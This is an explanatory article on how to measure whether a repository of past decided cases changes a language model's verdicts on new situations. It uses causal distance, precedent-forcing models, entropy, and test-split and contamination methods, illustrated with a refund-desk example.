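# Measuring how much a case repository constrains a language model's decisions on new situations

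## What is a case repository, and how does it guide a model?

A case repository is a collection of decided cases kept to guide later decisions. Each case describes a specific situation and gives the verdict someone reached on it. For example, a case might record a refund request and the shop's decision to deny it, or a forum comment and the moderators' decision to remove it. Courts in common-law countries have long used past cases this way. Since 2023, researchers have proposed doing the same for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text in response to input text, called the prompt.

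The usual alternative to a case is a principle, a general rule stated without a worked case, such as "treat customers fairly" or "refund any game returned within 14 days". Most proposals combine the two, so anyone who builds a repository has to ask what the cases add. This matters most for situations not yet in the repository, because those are the ones it exists to help with.

### One request, decided twice

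*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a refund request to Steam, Valve's online game shop. A customer bought a cooperative survival game nine days ago, has played it for three hours, and wants a refund because an update removed the online co-op mode advertised on the store page. Under Steam's policy, which the researchers paraphrased, buyers can get a refund for any reason within 14 days of purchase if they have played for less than two hours. Outside those limits, they may still ask, and Steam reviews the request without promising a refund. This customer has played for more than two hours, so the decision is at Steam's discretion.

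The researchers gave the policy and the request to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and told it to decide by the written criteria. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. In six runs, it denied the refund five times and approved it once.

They then put three past cases beside the request. A past case used in this way is a precedent, and the new request is the target case. All three customers had made the same complaint about the lost co-op mode, and all three had been denied. One wanted a refund for unspent in-game currency, which the policy excludes for games that Valve did not make. Another had lost the right to a refund because of a cheating ban on the game. The third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. With these precedents in the prompt, the model denied the target request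 in all six runs, so it appeared to follow precedent.

### Where the cases come from

A refund desk that has operated for years already has its past cases on file, but a chatbot that gives legal or medical advice rarely has such a record, so someone has to build one. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this with input from experts, the public and a language model. OpenAI funded the work through a grant programme on democratic input to AI.

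They started with 33 questions about legal problems, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company collects and sells user data, runs advertisements in the games and asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The team then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, nearly all practising lawyers, and asked them which facts would change their view of how an AI system should answer. For the game company, these included whether minors used the games and whether the advertisers also collected data.

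Each such fact became a dimension for varying the case. The researchers gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 a case, a dimension and the number of variants they wanted. When the dimension was what the advertisers do with data, GPT-4 wrote three versions: the advertisers collect nothing, they collect data and keep it to themselves, or they collect data and share it with the company. This way, a few dozen questions can grow into a large repository without anyone writing each case by hand.

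Under the proposal, verdicts come from members of the public who are paid to do the work online. Each worker reads a case with five possible responses, ranging from a refusal to a detailed answer with legal facts, and rates each response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is and how likely it is to do harm. Workers can also correct variants that make no sense. A verdict therefore records which kinds of answer people found acceptable, not just "approve" or "deny". Feng and colleagues warn that some cases make weak precedents, either because people have no firm view of them or because they lack a key detail.

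Caputo (2026) criticises the division of labour in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay that compares the guidance of AI models with legal theory. Caputo, who has since begun working with the same team, objects that the experts decide in advance which differences between cases matter, and that other people have no say in it. He would rather let members of the public choose principles, have a model generate applications of them, and ask the same people whether each application is right.

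In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) goes further and gives the task to a court. In this thought experiment, a country's citizens draft a set of principles for AI, and an "AI Court" hears complaints that a system has broken them. The court's rulings form a public repository of AI case law. Abiri's example is a lending system that refuses loans to qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than to white applicants with similar finances. A ruling against it would show what the principle of fairness requires of later lending systems.

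### How cases and principles reach a model

A repository can reach a model through the prompt or through training. Using the prompt leaves the model unchanged, and a program places a few relevant cases next to the new one. If the repository is large, the program first has to select those cases. Chen and Zhang (2025) did this by text similarity in *Case Law Grounding*, an experiment that compared past decisions with written rules. A language model turns each case into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then retrieves the stored cases whose lists are closest to that of the new case.

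Closeness in this sense only approximates relevance. Two refund requests can share almost every word but differ in the one fact that decides them, such as whether the player was banned for cheating. Chen and Zhang added a step in which the person or model making the decision marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable.

Once the cases are in the prompt, they work as examples. A language model continues a text in keeping with what came earlier, so a few solved examples before a question shift the answer toward the pattern they share. Caputo mentions the common advice that chatbot users show the model some examples of the reasoning they want before asking their question. If the program leaves the examples out of the next prompt, the model answers as it did before they were added.

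In training, developers use the cases and their verdicts as examples and adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, until its output fits them better. The model then needs no cases in its prompt. Abiri intends the AI Court's rulings to be used this way, though mainly for new models, because precedents take time to collect and debate and nobody can keep retraining a model that is already in use. Feng and colleagues see an advantage in keeping their repository separate from any particular model, because a community can then keep using it when it changes models. To measure the effect of retrieved cases, an evaluator can delete them from the prompt and ask again, but to measure the effect of training, the evaluator needs a second model that never trained on the cases, because they cannot simply be deleted from the weights.

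Principles reach a model by the same routes. The Steam policy, for example, was in the prompt. The best-known way to train a model on principles is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. In the older method, as Caputo describes it, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model toward the kind of answer people prefer. In Constitutional AI, another AI model compares the answers, using a written list of principles called the constitution. Anthropic drew the constitution for its first experiments from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

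### The case for cases and the case for principles

People can often agree on what should happen in a case while disagreeing about why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and Caputo applies the idea to AI. One of his examples is the protection of minors online. Many people would accept that an internet service should treat minors differently from adults, though their reasons might be quite different. A repository can record the outcome without specifying the reason. That suits a society whose members hold different values, whereas a list of principles chosen by majority vote binds the minority in every case.

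Cases also clarify vague words. Caputo uses the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park to show that people need examples of a "vehicle" before they can apply the word to something new. He makes the same point about a model that has to be "just". A model given only the word relies on whatever sense of justice its training text contained. If it also has a range of cases that people have decided justly, it can extend the pattern in them, and the people who chose the cases know what they contain. Caputo therefore expects more predictable outcomes. Chen and Zhang describe a similar problem with written rules for online communities, which are ambiguous in borderline cases and which different moderators interpret differently.

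Principles have the advantage of being short. Constitutional AI argues, in Caputo's account, that people need only write the principles, whereas the older method required tens of thousands of separate judgements. Changes to the principles pass quickly into the next round of training. A short list is also easier to discuss in public. Abiri values written constitutions for AI because people can read and dispute them, and faults Anthropic mainly for writing its own. Anthropic has tried a more open procedure, in which about a thousand people proposed and voted on principles, producing a list of 75. A citizen can read that list in a few minutes, but several thousand cases would take far longer.

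A principle also applies, if only loosely, when no past case is similar. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model on little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. It detected harmful content better than a model trained by the older method, but the researchers also saw a weakness in the approach, since the model had to infer what "good for humanity" meant from its training text. Cases alone, however, do not determine which similarities matter, and any two situations, as Sunstein grants, are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. The less a new situation resembles any precedent, the more freedom there is to pick a convenient analogy. Feng and colleagues accept that some questions will have no close precedent, and would add them to the repository as they come up.

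Hardly anyone in this debate wants to use cases alone. Feng and colleagues offer their repository as a complement to a constitution, and Caputo thinks it may work best to use cases to specify what a constitution's principles mean. These are arguments about what cases ought to do for a model, and Caputo says that only experiments can show which combination works.

### Why agreement with precedent proves little

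A model's agreement with its repository is hard to attribute to the repository if the model would usually make the same decision without it. In the Steam request, the model denied the refund all six times when given three precedents in which refunds were denied, but it had also denied it five times out of six with no precedents. A model that denies at that rate will deny six times in a row about a third of the time by chance ((5/6)^6 ≈ 0.33), so the six denials are very weak evidence that the precedents affected its decisions.

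Such agreement can arise because the person who wrote the precedents judged them by the same policy that the model had in its prompt, and two readers of one policy often reach the same verdict independently. The model may also have learned from its training text how shops usually treat customers who are over the limit.

A precedent that a model cites may have played little part in its decision, which is a reason for caution about Abiri's suggestion that models name the precedents they relied on for audits. Human judges can also cite reasons that did not lead them to their decisions. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes supported the result with an analogy. On Sunstein's reading, which Caputo reports, Holmes had reached his conclusion from a broad idea of public welfare and fitted the analogy to it afterwards.

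Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who says that precedent "constrains judges in some cases to follow decisions they do not agree with". The corresponding test for a model is whether it decides a request differently because of the repository. This requires comparing its decisions with the repository in place to its decisions on the same request with the precedents removed or altered. Yao and colleagues tried both removing and altering the precedents for the Steam request. When they changed only the recorded verdicts of the three past cases, from denial to approval, the model approved the refund in all six runs.

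## What does it mean for past cases to constrain a new decision?

The Steam precedents constrained the model in a causal sense, since switching their verdicts changed what it decided. Lawyers who say a judge is bound by precedent usually mean that the past cases leave only one acceptable outcome, whatever the judge decides. Precedents can also make a model's decisions easier to predict, by leading it to give one verdict consistently where it would otherwise vary. Each of these kinds of constraint has its own measure, and the same repository can score high on one and zero on another.

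### Causal influence

To measure causal influence, an evaluator gives the model the same target case many times with the repository and many times without it, and keeps everything else in the prompt the same. Each set of runs gives a distribution, meaning the share of runs that end in each verdict. If P(v) is the share of verdict v with the repository and Q(v) is its share without, the distance between the two distributions is

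D = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

where the sum covers all possible verdicts. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets of runs have no verdict in common. Suppose a refund desk can approve a request, deny it or pass it to a manager, and the precedents change the shares from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 30, 30 and 40 per cent. Then D = ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, because a fifth of the decisions have moved. With only two verdicts, D is the absolute difference in approval rates.

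For the Steam request, the approval rate was 1/6 without precedents and 0 with three denials, so D is about 0.17. With the same three cases marked as approvals, the rate was 1, so D is about 0.83. An evaluator can also compare two repositories directly. The rates with denials and with approvals differ by 1, the largest possible value. Any difference in this comparison comes from the verdicts, because the facts stay the same. Removing the precedents also removes their facts and shortens the prompt, so those changes could affect the rate too.

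D tends to be too high when there are few runs. Two sets of runs differ by chance, and because D uses the absolute value, every such difference looks like influence. If a model approves a request half the time, the approval rates in two sets of six runs will differ by 0.23 on average even when the repository has no effect. Comparing two sets of runs that both lack the repository gives a rough estimate of this error.

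### Precedents that force an outcome

D also ignores the direction in which precedents move a decision. A model that denied refunds because its precedents were approvals would score as high as one that followed them. To judge direction, the evaluator has to know which verdict the precedents call for. For some targets, this can be determined using the philosopher John Horty's "result model," a formal theory of how precedent binds courts.

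In the version that van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) use in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a case consists of a set of facts and one of two outcomes. Each fact is a value on a dimension, such as a person's age, and each dimension has an order, which fixes the values that favour one outcome more than the other. A new case is at least as strong for an outcome as a precedent if it is at least as strong on every dimension. The precedent then forces its own outcome on the new case. In symbols, a repository C forces outcome s on a target F if C contains a case (G, s) such that

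G(d) ⪯ₛ F(d) for every dimension d,

where ⪯ₛ means "favours s no more strongly than". For example, suppose a court has judged a 30-year-old with five earlier offences to be at high risk of reoffending. If youth and earlier offences both count towards high risk, that decision forces the same verdict on a 24-year-old with ten.

Suppose a refund desk considers only the days since purchase and the hours played, and fewer of either favours approval. Its repository has two cases: an approval at 10 days and three hours, and a denial at 20 days and six hours. The evaluator tests the desk on 20 targets, one for each combination of 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 days with one, three, five or seven hours. The approval forces the outcome of the four targets with at most 10 days and at most three hours. The denial forces the outcome of the two with at least 20 days and at least six hours. If the desk then denies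 a request at 12 days and four hours, this third case forces the outcomes of four more targets, marked below with an asterisk.

| | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days | 20 days | 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | approve | approve | open | open | open |
| 3 hours | approve | approve | open | open | open |
| 5 hours | open | open | deny* | deny* | deny* |
| 7 hours | open | open | deny* | deny | deny |

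Coverage is the share of targets whose outcome the repository forces. Here it rises from 6 of 20 targets (30%) to 10 of 20 (50%). One target, at 10 days and 3 hours, exactly repeats the approved precedent, so a real test would leave it out. Coverage depends on the repository and the choice of targets, so the evaluator can calculate it before running any model.

A new case can add to coverage but never reduce it, though some situations tend to remain undecided by precedent. For example, no precedent decides a request that comes later than every approved one and has less playing time than every denied one. Van Woerkom and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no finite repository can cover every combination of age and number of earlier offences.

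The third precedent also makes the second one redundant, because the 12-day denial forces a denial for every request where the 20-day denial does. Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case a landmark if no other case in the repository forces its outcome, and they show that the landmarks alone force every outcome that the full repository forces. Deleting the 20-day denial would therefore leave coverage unchanged, but it might still change a language model's decisions, because the prompt would contain one denial instead of two.

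Coverage does not depend on what the model decides. For that, the evaluator takes the forced targets and counts how often the model gives the forced verdict. The gain in following is the difference the repository makes to that share:

gain = (share decided as forced, with the repository) − (share decided as forced, without it).

The subtraction removes the agreement that would have occurred without the precedents. When there are two possible verdicts, the gain on a forced target is the change in the approval rate, counted as positive if it is towards the forced outcome and negative if it is away. The gain over a set of forced targets therefore cannot exceed the average D, and it is lower whenever the precedents move some decisions the wrong way.

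### When the repository records reasons

Horty's second theory, the reason model, also uses the court's reasons for its decision. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) set out both theories in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, using factors instead of dimensions. A factor is a fact that is either present or absent and always favours the same side.

One of their examples is a lawsuit over a trade secret. Two factors favour the plaintiff: the defendant obtained the secret by deception, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. Two favour the defendant: the information was available elsewhere, and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The court finds for the plaintiff and gives the deception as its reason.

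Suppose that in a later lawsuit the defendant again used deception and the information was again available elsewhere, but the plaintiff had taken no security measures. Under the result model, a judge could decide either way, because the new case lacks one of the factors that favoured the plaintiff in the precedent. Under the reason model, the plaintiff has to win, because the earlier court treated deception alone as enough to outweigh both of the defendant's factors, and the new case has only one of them. If the product could also be reverse-engineered, the defendant would have a factor that the earlier court never weighed, and a judge could decide either way.

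Recording reasons therefore increases coverage without adding cases. The "incompletely theorized agreements" that Caputo recommends leave out the reasons so that people can agree on the verdicts, but a repository without reasons will force fewer new decisions.

Liu and colleagues give open cases a separate value from a win for either party, because a judge may develop the law in either direction in those cases. An evaluator should likewise exclude open targets when calculating the gain in following, because no verdict on them could obey or disobey the past cases.

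### Uncertainty removed

If a model sometimes approves a request and sometimes denies it, precedents may make its verdict more predictable. Entropy, a measure from information theory, expresses this unpredictability in bits:

H = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v).

With two verdicts, the entropy H is 1 bit when the model approves half the time and 0 when it always gives the same verdict. The uncertainty the repository removes is the entropy without it minus the entropy with it. If precedents raise the approval rate from 50% to 90%, the entropy falls from 1 bit to −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits, so they remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

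The Steam request shows how far this can differ from causal influence. Without precedents, the approval rate of 1/6 gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Three denials brought the rate to 0 and three approvals brought it to 1, so each set of precedents removed all 0.65 bits, although D was 0.17 for the denials and 0.83 for the approvals. These figures are rough because each rate comes from only six runs.

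Entropy can also miss a complete reversal. If a model always denies a request before reading the precedents and always approves it afterward, every decision has changed, but the entropy is zero both times. Entropy here is measured over repeated runs of one prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the verdict stays the same when the request is reworded.

### How the measures come apart

The next table shows all three measures for five targets from the refund grid, with all three precedents in the repository. The approval rates are invented for illustration.

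| Target | Forced outcome | Approval rate without → with | D | Gain | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days, 1 hour | approve | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days, 3 hours | approve | 0.20 → 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 15 days, 5 hours | deny | 0.50 → 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0.53 |
| 25 days, 7 hours | deny | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.53 |
| 20 days, 1 hour | none | 0.50 → 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.53 |

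At five days and one hour, the precedents force an approval and the model always approves, but it would have done so without them. At 25 days and seven hours, two past denials force a denial, but the precedents shift the model towards approval, and it now approves half the time. D has the same value there as at 15 days and five hours, where the model moved towards the forced verdict.

At 20 days and one hour, the precedents force neither outcome, but they make the model deny far more often. The model may have drawn a sensible analogy with the earlier denials, or it may have treated a long wait as grounds for denial even though the denied customers had also played much longer. The result model cannot distinguish these explanations, so the evaluator would need a reference verdict, which is an answer that people have agreed to count as correct. A repository is meant to help with situations that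 its cases do not already settle, so much of its value may lie in targets like this one.

Averages hide these differences. Across the four forced targets, the mean D is 0.35 but the gain is only 0.15. Reporting only D would overstate how closely the model follows its precedents, while reporting only the gain would understate how much they affect it.

### Contradictory precedents

The precedents so far have agreed with each other, but the people who decide cases often disagree. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example with two trade-secret cases. In both, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the product could be reverse-engineered. The plaintiff won the first case despite having disclosed the secret to outsiders, and lost the second despite having disclosed nothing and been deceived. If a new case involves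 security measures, a reverse-engineerable product, disclosure to outsiders and deception, the first precedent forces a win for the plaintiff and the second forces a win for the defendant.

High coverage doesn't show that a repository is good, because one odd decision can raise coverage a lot. Suppose a generous employee at the refund desk approves a request at 25 days and seven hours. Under the result model, that approval forces an approval on all 20 targets, including the six on which the earlier denials force a denial. A simple count would now put coverage at 100%, even though no verdict on those six is consistent with all the precedents. Counting only targets with exactly one forced outcome makes more sense, but coverage still rises from 50% to 70% because of a decision that was probably a mistake.

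When precedents conflict, a low D can mean either that they have little effect or that their effects cancel out. Suppose a model approves a request 50% of the time without precedents, 80% of the time after reading an approval, and 20% of the time after reading a denial. If it approves 50% of the time after reading both, D is zero for the repository as a whole, although each precedent has an effect of 0.3 on its own. The evaluator has to test the precedents separately to detect these effects. Conflicting precedents can also make a model less certain than it was without any, in which case the uncertainty removed is negative.

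Past cases can contradict each other even when each was decided correctly. In *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021) consider two homicide cases with identical recorded facts, one ending in a conviction and the other in an acquittal. The acquitted defendant may have been a minor, which the record had no way to express. Adding age to the record would then resolve the contradiction, whereas deleting one of the cases would discard a sound decision.

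Courts resolve conflicts between precedents by the rank of the court and the date of the decision, and Di Florio and colleagues build both into their logic. In one example, six precedents bear on a new case. Two don't bind the court deciding the case because they come from lower courts, and another is no longer binding because the Supreme Court later ruled the other way. A repository for language models could use the same rules if it recorded who decided each case and when. A repository based on ratings from paid online workers has no such hierarchy, so its designers would need another rule, such as a majority vote.

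### Constraint in real datasets

Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the result model to several datasets to see how often real records behave like precedents. They tested only the data, not a language model. For each dataset, they counted the landmarks and calculated the share of cases that are consistent, meaning that no other case forces the opposite outcome.

One dataset came from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It covers 5,873 people and records whether each reoffended within two years. Only 8.1% of the cases were consistent. Much of the conflict came from a few outliers, such as a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. Under the result model, his case forces the outcome "did not reoffend" on all 4,036 people with a less risky profile, but 1,765 of them did reoffend.

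The researchers' explanation is that reoffending is an event rather than a decision, and nobody commits or avoids a crime to be consistent with an earlier case. To test this, they reduced the data to age and number of earlier offences and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Consistency rose from 4.2% to 100%, and six landmarks were enough to force the outcome of every other case. This is a reason for a repository to store what people decided rather than what happened afterwards.

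A high consistency score can mislead, however, if it is reported without coverage. In a dataset of 7,010 fictional telephone customers, the score depended on how the researchers chose the direction of each dimension. When they used each feature's separate correlation with the outcome, 59.2% of cases were consistent. When they used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the effects of all the features together, 95.6% were. But the number of landmarks rose from 1,259 to 6,009, so only about one case in seven had its recorded outcome forced by another. The cases rarely contradicted each other partly because so few were comparable. The COMPAS data had the opposite problem, with only 88 landmarks and contradictions almost everywhere.

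Some facts have no fixed direction. Another dataset concerns a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The pensioner must live within a certain distance of the hospital if the spouse is an inpatient, but beyond that distance if the spouse is an outpatient. The result model assumes that each dimension favours the same outcome whatever the other facts are, and only 48.5% to 71.1% of the cases were consistent, depending on the method. When the researchers removed distance, type of patient and sex, which also had no fixed direction, and relabelled the cases by the remaining rules, all of them were consistent. Refund requests can have the same problem. Long playing time usually counts against a refund, but it supports a customer who complains that the game crashes in its final chapter.

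### Text without a list of factors

Days and hours are numbers, but most requests to a chatbot are free text, and there is no agreement on which facts in them count. The choice of facts affects which targets are forced. If the refund desk also considers how many refunds a customer has already had, approving a first-time applicant no longer forces it to approve someone requesting a tenth refund. Each added dimension gives a new case another way to be weaker than the precedent, so an evaluator who lists enough dimensions will find that almost nothing is forced.

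Bench-Capon and Atkinson offer one reply from legal theory. They argue that a court first decides which factors the facts of a case give rise to, and that precedent constrains the decision only after that. Dimensions such as the number of days help organise the facts in the first stage. An evaluator can similarly have people read each text and mark its factors before anyone works out what the precedents force. Readers may still disagree about the factors, but their marks show where they disagree, and the evaluator can leave out those targets.

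Omissions in a text are also hard to interpret. If a refund request does not mention a cheating ban, the customer may have no ban, or may have one and not disclose it. Prakken (2021) examines the corresponding distinction in formal models, between a factor that is absent and one that the case expressly negates. Instructions for marking texts need a rule for factors that a text does not mention.

The evaluator can also choose the facts first and write the text around them, as in the refund grid. Feng and colleagues' expert workshops produced lists of facts that could be used for this. The evaluator then knows each target's factors in advance, though Caputo's complaint applies again because a few people have decided which differences matter. The method works best in narrow fields. Van Woerkom and colleagues mention that the Dutch national police have built the result model into a system that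 helps staff classify web shops.

Van Woerkom and colleagues also suggest taking the direction of each dimension from the system under study instead of from people. An evaluator might check whether a model becomes less likely to approve refunds as playing time increases, and use that direction to work out which decisions the precedents force. This avoids imposing an outsider's view, but the test then shows only whether the model follows the precedents under directions taken from its own behavior, which may differ from those of the people who decided the cases.

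An evaluator can calculate both D and entropy for any text, because neither requires a list of factors. But without factors, the result model cannot supply the direction, so people have to read the precedents and judge which verdict they support.

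## How can the test cases be kept new?

A repository is meant for new situations, so the cases that test it should also be new. A held-out case is one that the evaluator keeps out of the repository, and out of any training on it, until the test. Evaluators usually get held-out cases from a random split, in which they shuffle the decided cases, set aside perhaps a fifth as targets, and put the rest in the repository. This keeps the targets out of the repository, but the repository often still contains close copies of them.

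### Why a random split is too easy

Suppose someone builds a repository by Feng and colleagues' method, in which GPT-4 writes variants of each question. If each question has ten variants and the evaluator holds out a fifth of all cases at random, then for each held-out case, about seven of the other nine variants stay in the repository. Many will have the same verdict as the held-out case. A program can then score well by copying the verdict of the most similar stored case, even if it ignores the policy.

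In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) measured this overlap in three collections of factual questions that had been randomly split into training and test sets. No test question exactly repeated a training question, but between 27.5% and 33.6% were paraphrases of one, mostly differing by a word or two. On a collection of search-engine questions, a program that copied the answer to the nearest training question scored 26.7%, about the same as BART, a trained language model, at 26.5%. The copying program got 69.4% of the paraphrased questions right. On questions whose answers did not occur in the training set, it got none right and BART got 0.8%.

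Random splits can also overstate a system's performance because all the cases come from one source. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared several kinds of split with fresh text of the sort users would expect a system to handle. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, a model made 80% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split but only 45% fewer on fresh text. In four of the seven tasks, models scored higher even on splits designed to be as hard as possible than on fresh text. The researchers therefore recommend collecting new test sets where possible. For a refund desk, that means testing on requests that arrive after the repository is complete.

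### Stricter splits

An evaluator who has no fresh cases can divide the existing ones so that related cases stay on the same side.

A split by family keeps every variant of one question, every comment in one forum thread or every request from one customer on the same side of the split, so a model can't copy from a sibling of the test case. It also prevents a subtler shortcut that *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) describes, in which a model recognises the source of an item, such as a person or a recording device, instead of learning the distinction under test. Family splits can change a comparison as well as lower the scores. *Refnd* (2026) compared how well a simple model and a more flexible one predicted the activity of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, against microbes. With a random split, their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.60 and 0.66. When each peptide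 family was kept on one side of the split, both correlations were about 0.51, and the flexible model's lead shrank from 0.065 to 0.022. Any lead that cases have over principles could shrink in the same way.

A split by date puts decisions up to a certain day in the repository and uses later ones as targets. This matches how a refund desk would use its records, and it excludes precedents decided after the target, perhaps with the target in mind. But routine requests recur, so a later case can still be a near-copy of an earlier one. Later cases can also differ for reasons unrelated to precedent, such as a change in policy. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) trained models on Ukrainian court decisions from three periods and found that performance declined across periods, even after extra training on Swiss cases.

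Splitting by combination holds out situations whose facts each appear in the repository, but never together. For example, the repository might contain customers who lost the co-op mode and customers with a cheating ban, while the targets are customers with both. No stored verdict covers the whole situation, so the language model has to weigh the facts against each other. To make this split, the evaluator needs cases whose facts are marked. People will usually have to supply the reference verdicts, because precedents often don't settle such combinations under the result model.

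The strictest of these splits holds out a whole topic, such as every request about in-game currency, so the model can't learn from the repository which verdict that topic usually gets. Where cases have no topic labels, a program can group them by similarity and hold out entire groups. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) did this for hate speech, using a model's internal representations of the posts, and the resulting test sets were also difficult for other models. Such a test may be too strict for a repository. If no past case is relevant to the new topic, a gain of zero is weak evidence of how the repository performs in ordinary use.

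Cross-split overlap is a better check of whether test cases are new than the name of a split. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) defines it as the share of training items that are similar to at least one test item. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* calculated it for existing biology benchmarks and found 97% overlap in one split by protein family and 76% in one split by date.

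### Removing duplicates

Evaluators can also search for cases that appear in both the training and test sets and delete the copies. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) combined this with a family split. It excluded from the training set any patent in the same family as a test patent, and then any patent with nearly the same wording as a test patent.

Comparing case numbers can miss copies. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), no test problem shared an identifier with a training problem, but 298 of 950 test rows (31.4%) repeated a training statement word for word under a new identifier. Copies can also be more common in some kinds of case than in others. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that 35.2% of the documents in a widely used test set had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set, with rates of 82% for specifications and 4% for handwritten pages. At a refund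 desk, most copies would probably be among the routine requests.

Paraphrases are much harder to catch. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3 for programming problems equivalent to test problems but worded differently. They then tried the standard removal methods on the confirmed pairs. The best single method removed 6.5% of the pairs, and all methods together removed 10.9% for one test and 0.6% for another. Comparing texts by meaning found more, but 15% to 40% of even the most similar pairs were not duplicates.

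For a case repository, deleting all similar test cases would also remove useful ones, such as two requests that are identical except that only one bans cheating. A model that copies the nearest verdict will get one of them wrong. It is better to delete exact copies and mark near-copies, so readers can see the results with and without the near-copies. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* did this, and excluding the repeated problems lowered its main score by only 0.006.

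### Verdicts that leak through the text

The text of a new case can still reveal its outcome. Most studies that predict court decisions use judgments as their input, which judges write after deciding the case. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) discusses this problem for the UK Employment Tribunal and cites earlier research in which performance fell when models had to use documents written before the ruling.

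Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, tested for leaked answers with a program that only searched the opening of each document for the names of the possible answers. On the task of telling Dutch court judgments from advisory opinions, the program got 96% right, compared with 50% for always giving the more common answer. Ovcharov then masked those names and gave the documents to nine language models. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 0.6 to 47.6 points, so the leak had hidden almost all the difference between them.

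The same leak could hide the effect of a repository, because a model can find the verdict in the request without using cases or principles. For example, an employee who has already denied a refund may summarise the request as an attempt to get around the rules. The evaluator should use the customer's original message where it survives, and run a simple word search before testing any model.

### Accuracy by distance to the nearest precedent

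A split gives one score, but a repository may help a lot with near-copies of its cases and not at all with anything else. To check for this, the evaluator measures each target's distance to its nearest precedent and plots accuracy against distance, with one line for the model with the repository and another for the principles-only condition, in which the model sees the principles but no cases.

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) plots such a curve for a type of drug molecule. Its accuracy score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.898 when training and test molecules could be very similar, and it fell to 0.652 at the strictest similarity limit the data allowed. A random split gave 0.902, so it was about as easy as the test that allowed very similar molecules.

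For text, the simplest distance is the one programs already use for retrieval. If people have marked the facts, the number of differing facts is more meaningful. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, instead defined distance by what a new problem still shared with an example. They started with 64 programming problems and made or selected others at increasing distances. The nearest kept the whole problem but required a different programming language. The next kept the underlying task but changed the story around it. Problems further away needed the same type of algorithm, and the furthest were recent problems with no intended connection.

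The researchers put a solved example in the prompt of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. When the new problem was the same task with a different story, the model's success rate rose from 29% to 63%. When the problems shared only a type of algorithm, the rate fell from 24% to 17%, and when they were unrelated, it fell from 22% to 10%. Programming differs from judgement, but a case repository could also improve decisions on similar cases and worsen them on less similar ones, and an average over all the test cases would hide this.

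Two baselines make the curve easier to interpret. The first copies the verdict of the nearest precedent, or the majority verdict of the nearest few. If the model does no better than this, its score is no evidence that it does more than look up similar cases. The second counts a target as correct if at least one retrieved case has the target's reference verdict. This is the highest score that choosing among the retrieved verdicts could achieve, though a model that also reads the policy can exceed it.

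In this invented example, a refund desk can approve a request, deny it or pass it to a manager. The evaluator sorts 500 held-out targets by distance, divides them into five groups of 100, and retrieves three precedents for each target. The figures are percentages of correct decisions.

| Distance to nearest precedent | Principles only | Principles and cases | Gain | Copy nearest verdict | Best available |
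|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest fifth | 70 | 90 | +20 | 92 | 98 |
| Second fifth | 68 | 69 | +1 | 68 | 91 |
| Third fifth | 66 | 66 | 0 | 55 | 84 |
| Fourth fifth | 65 | 64 | −1 | 46 | 79 |
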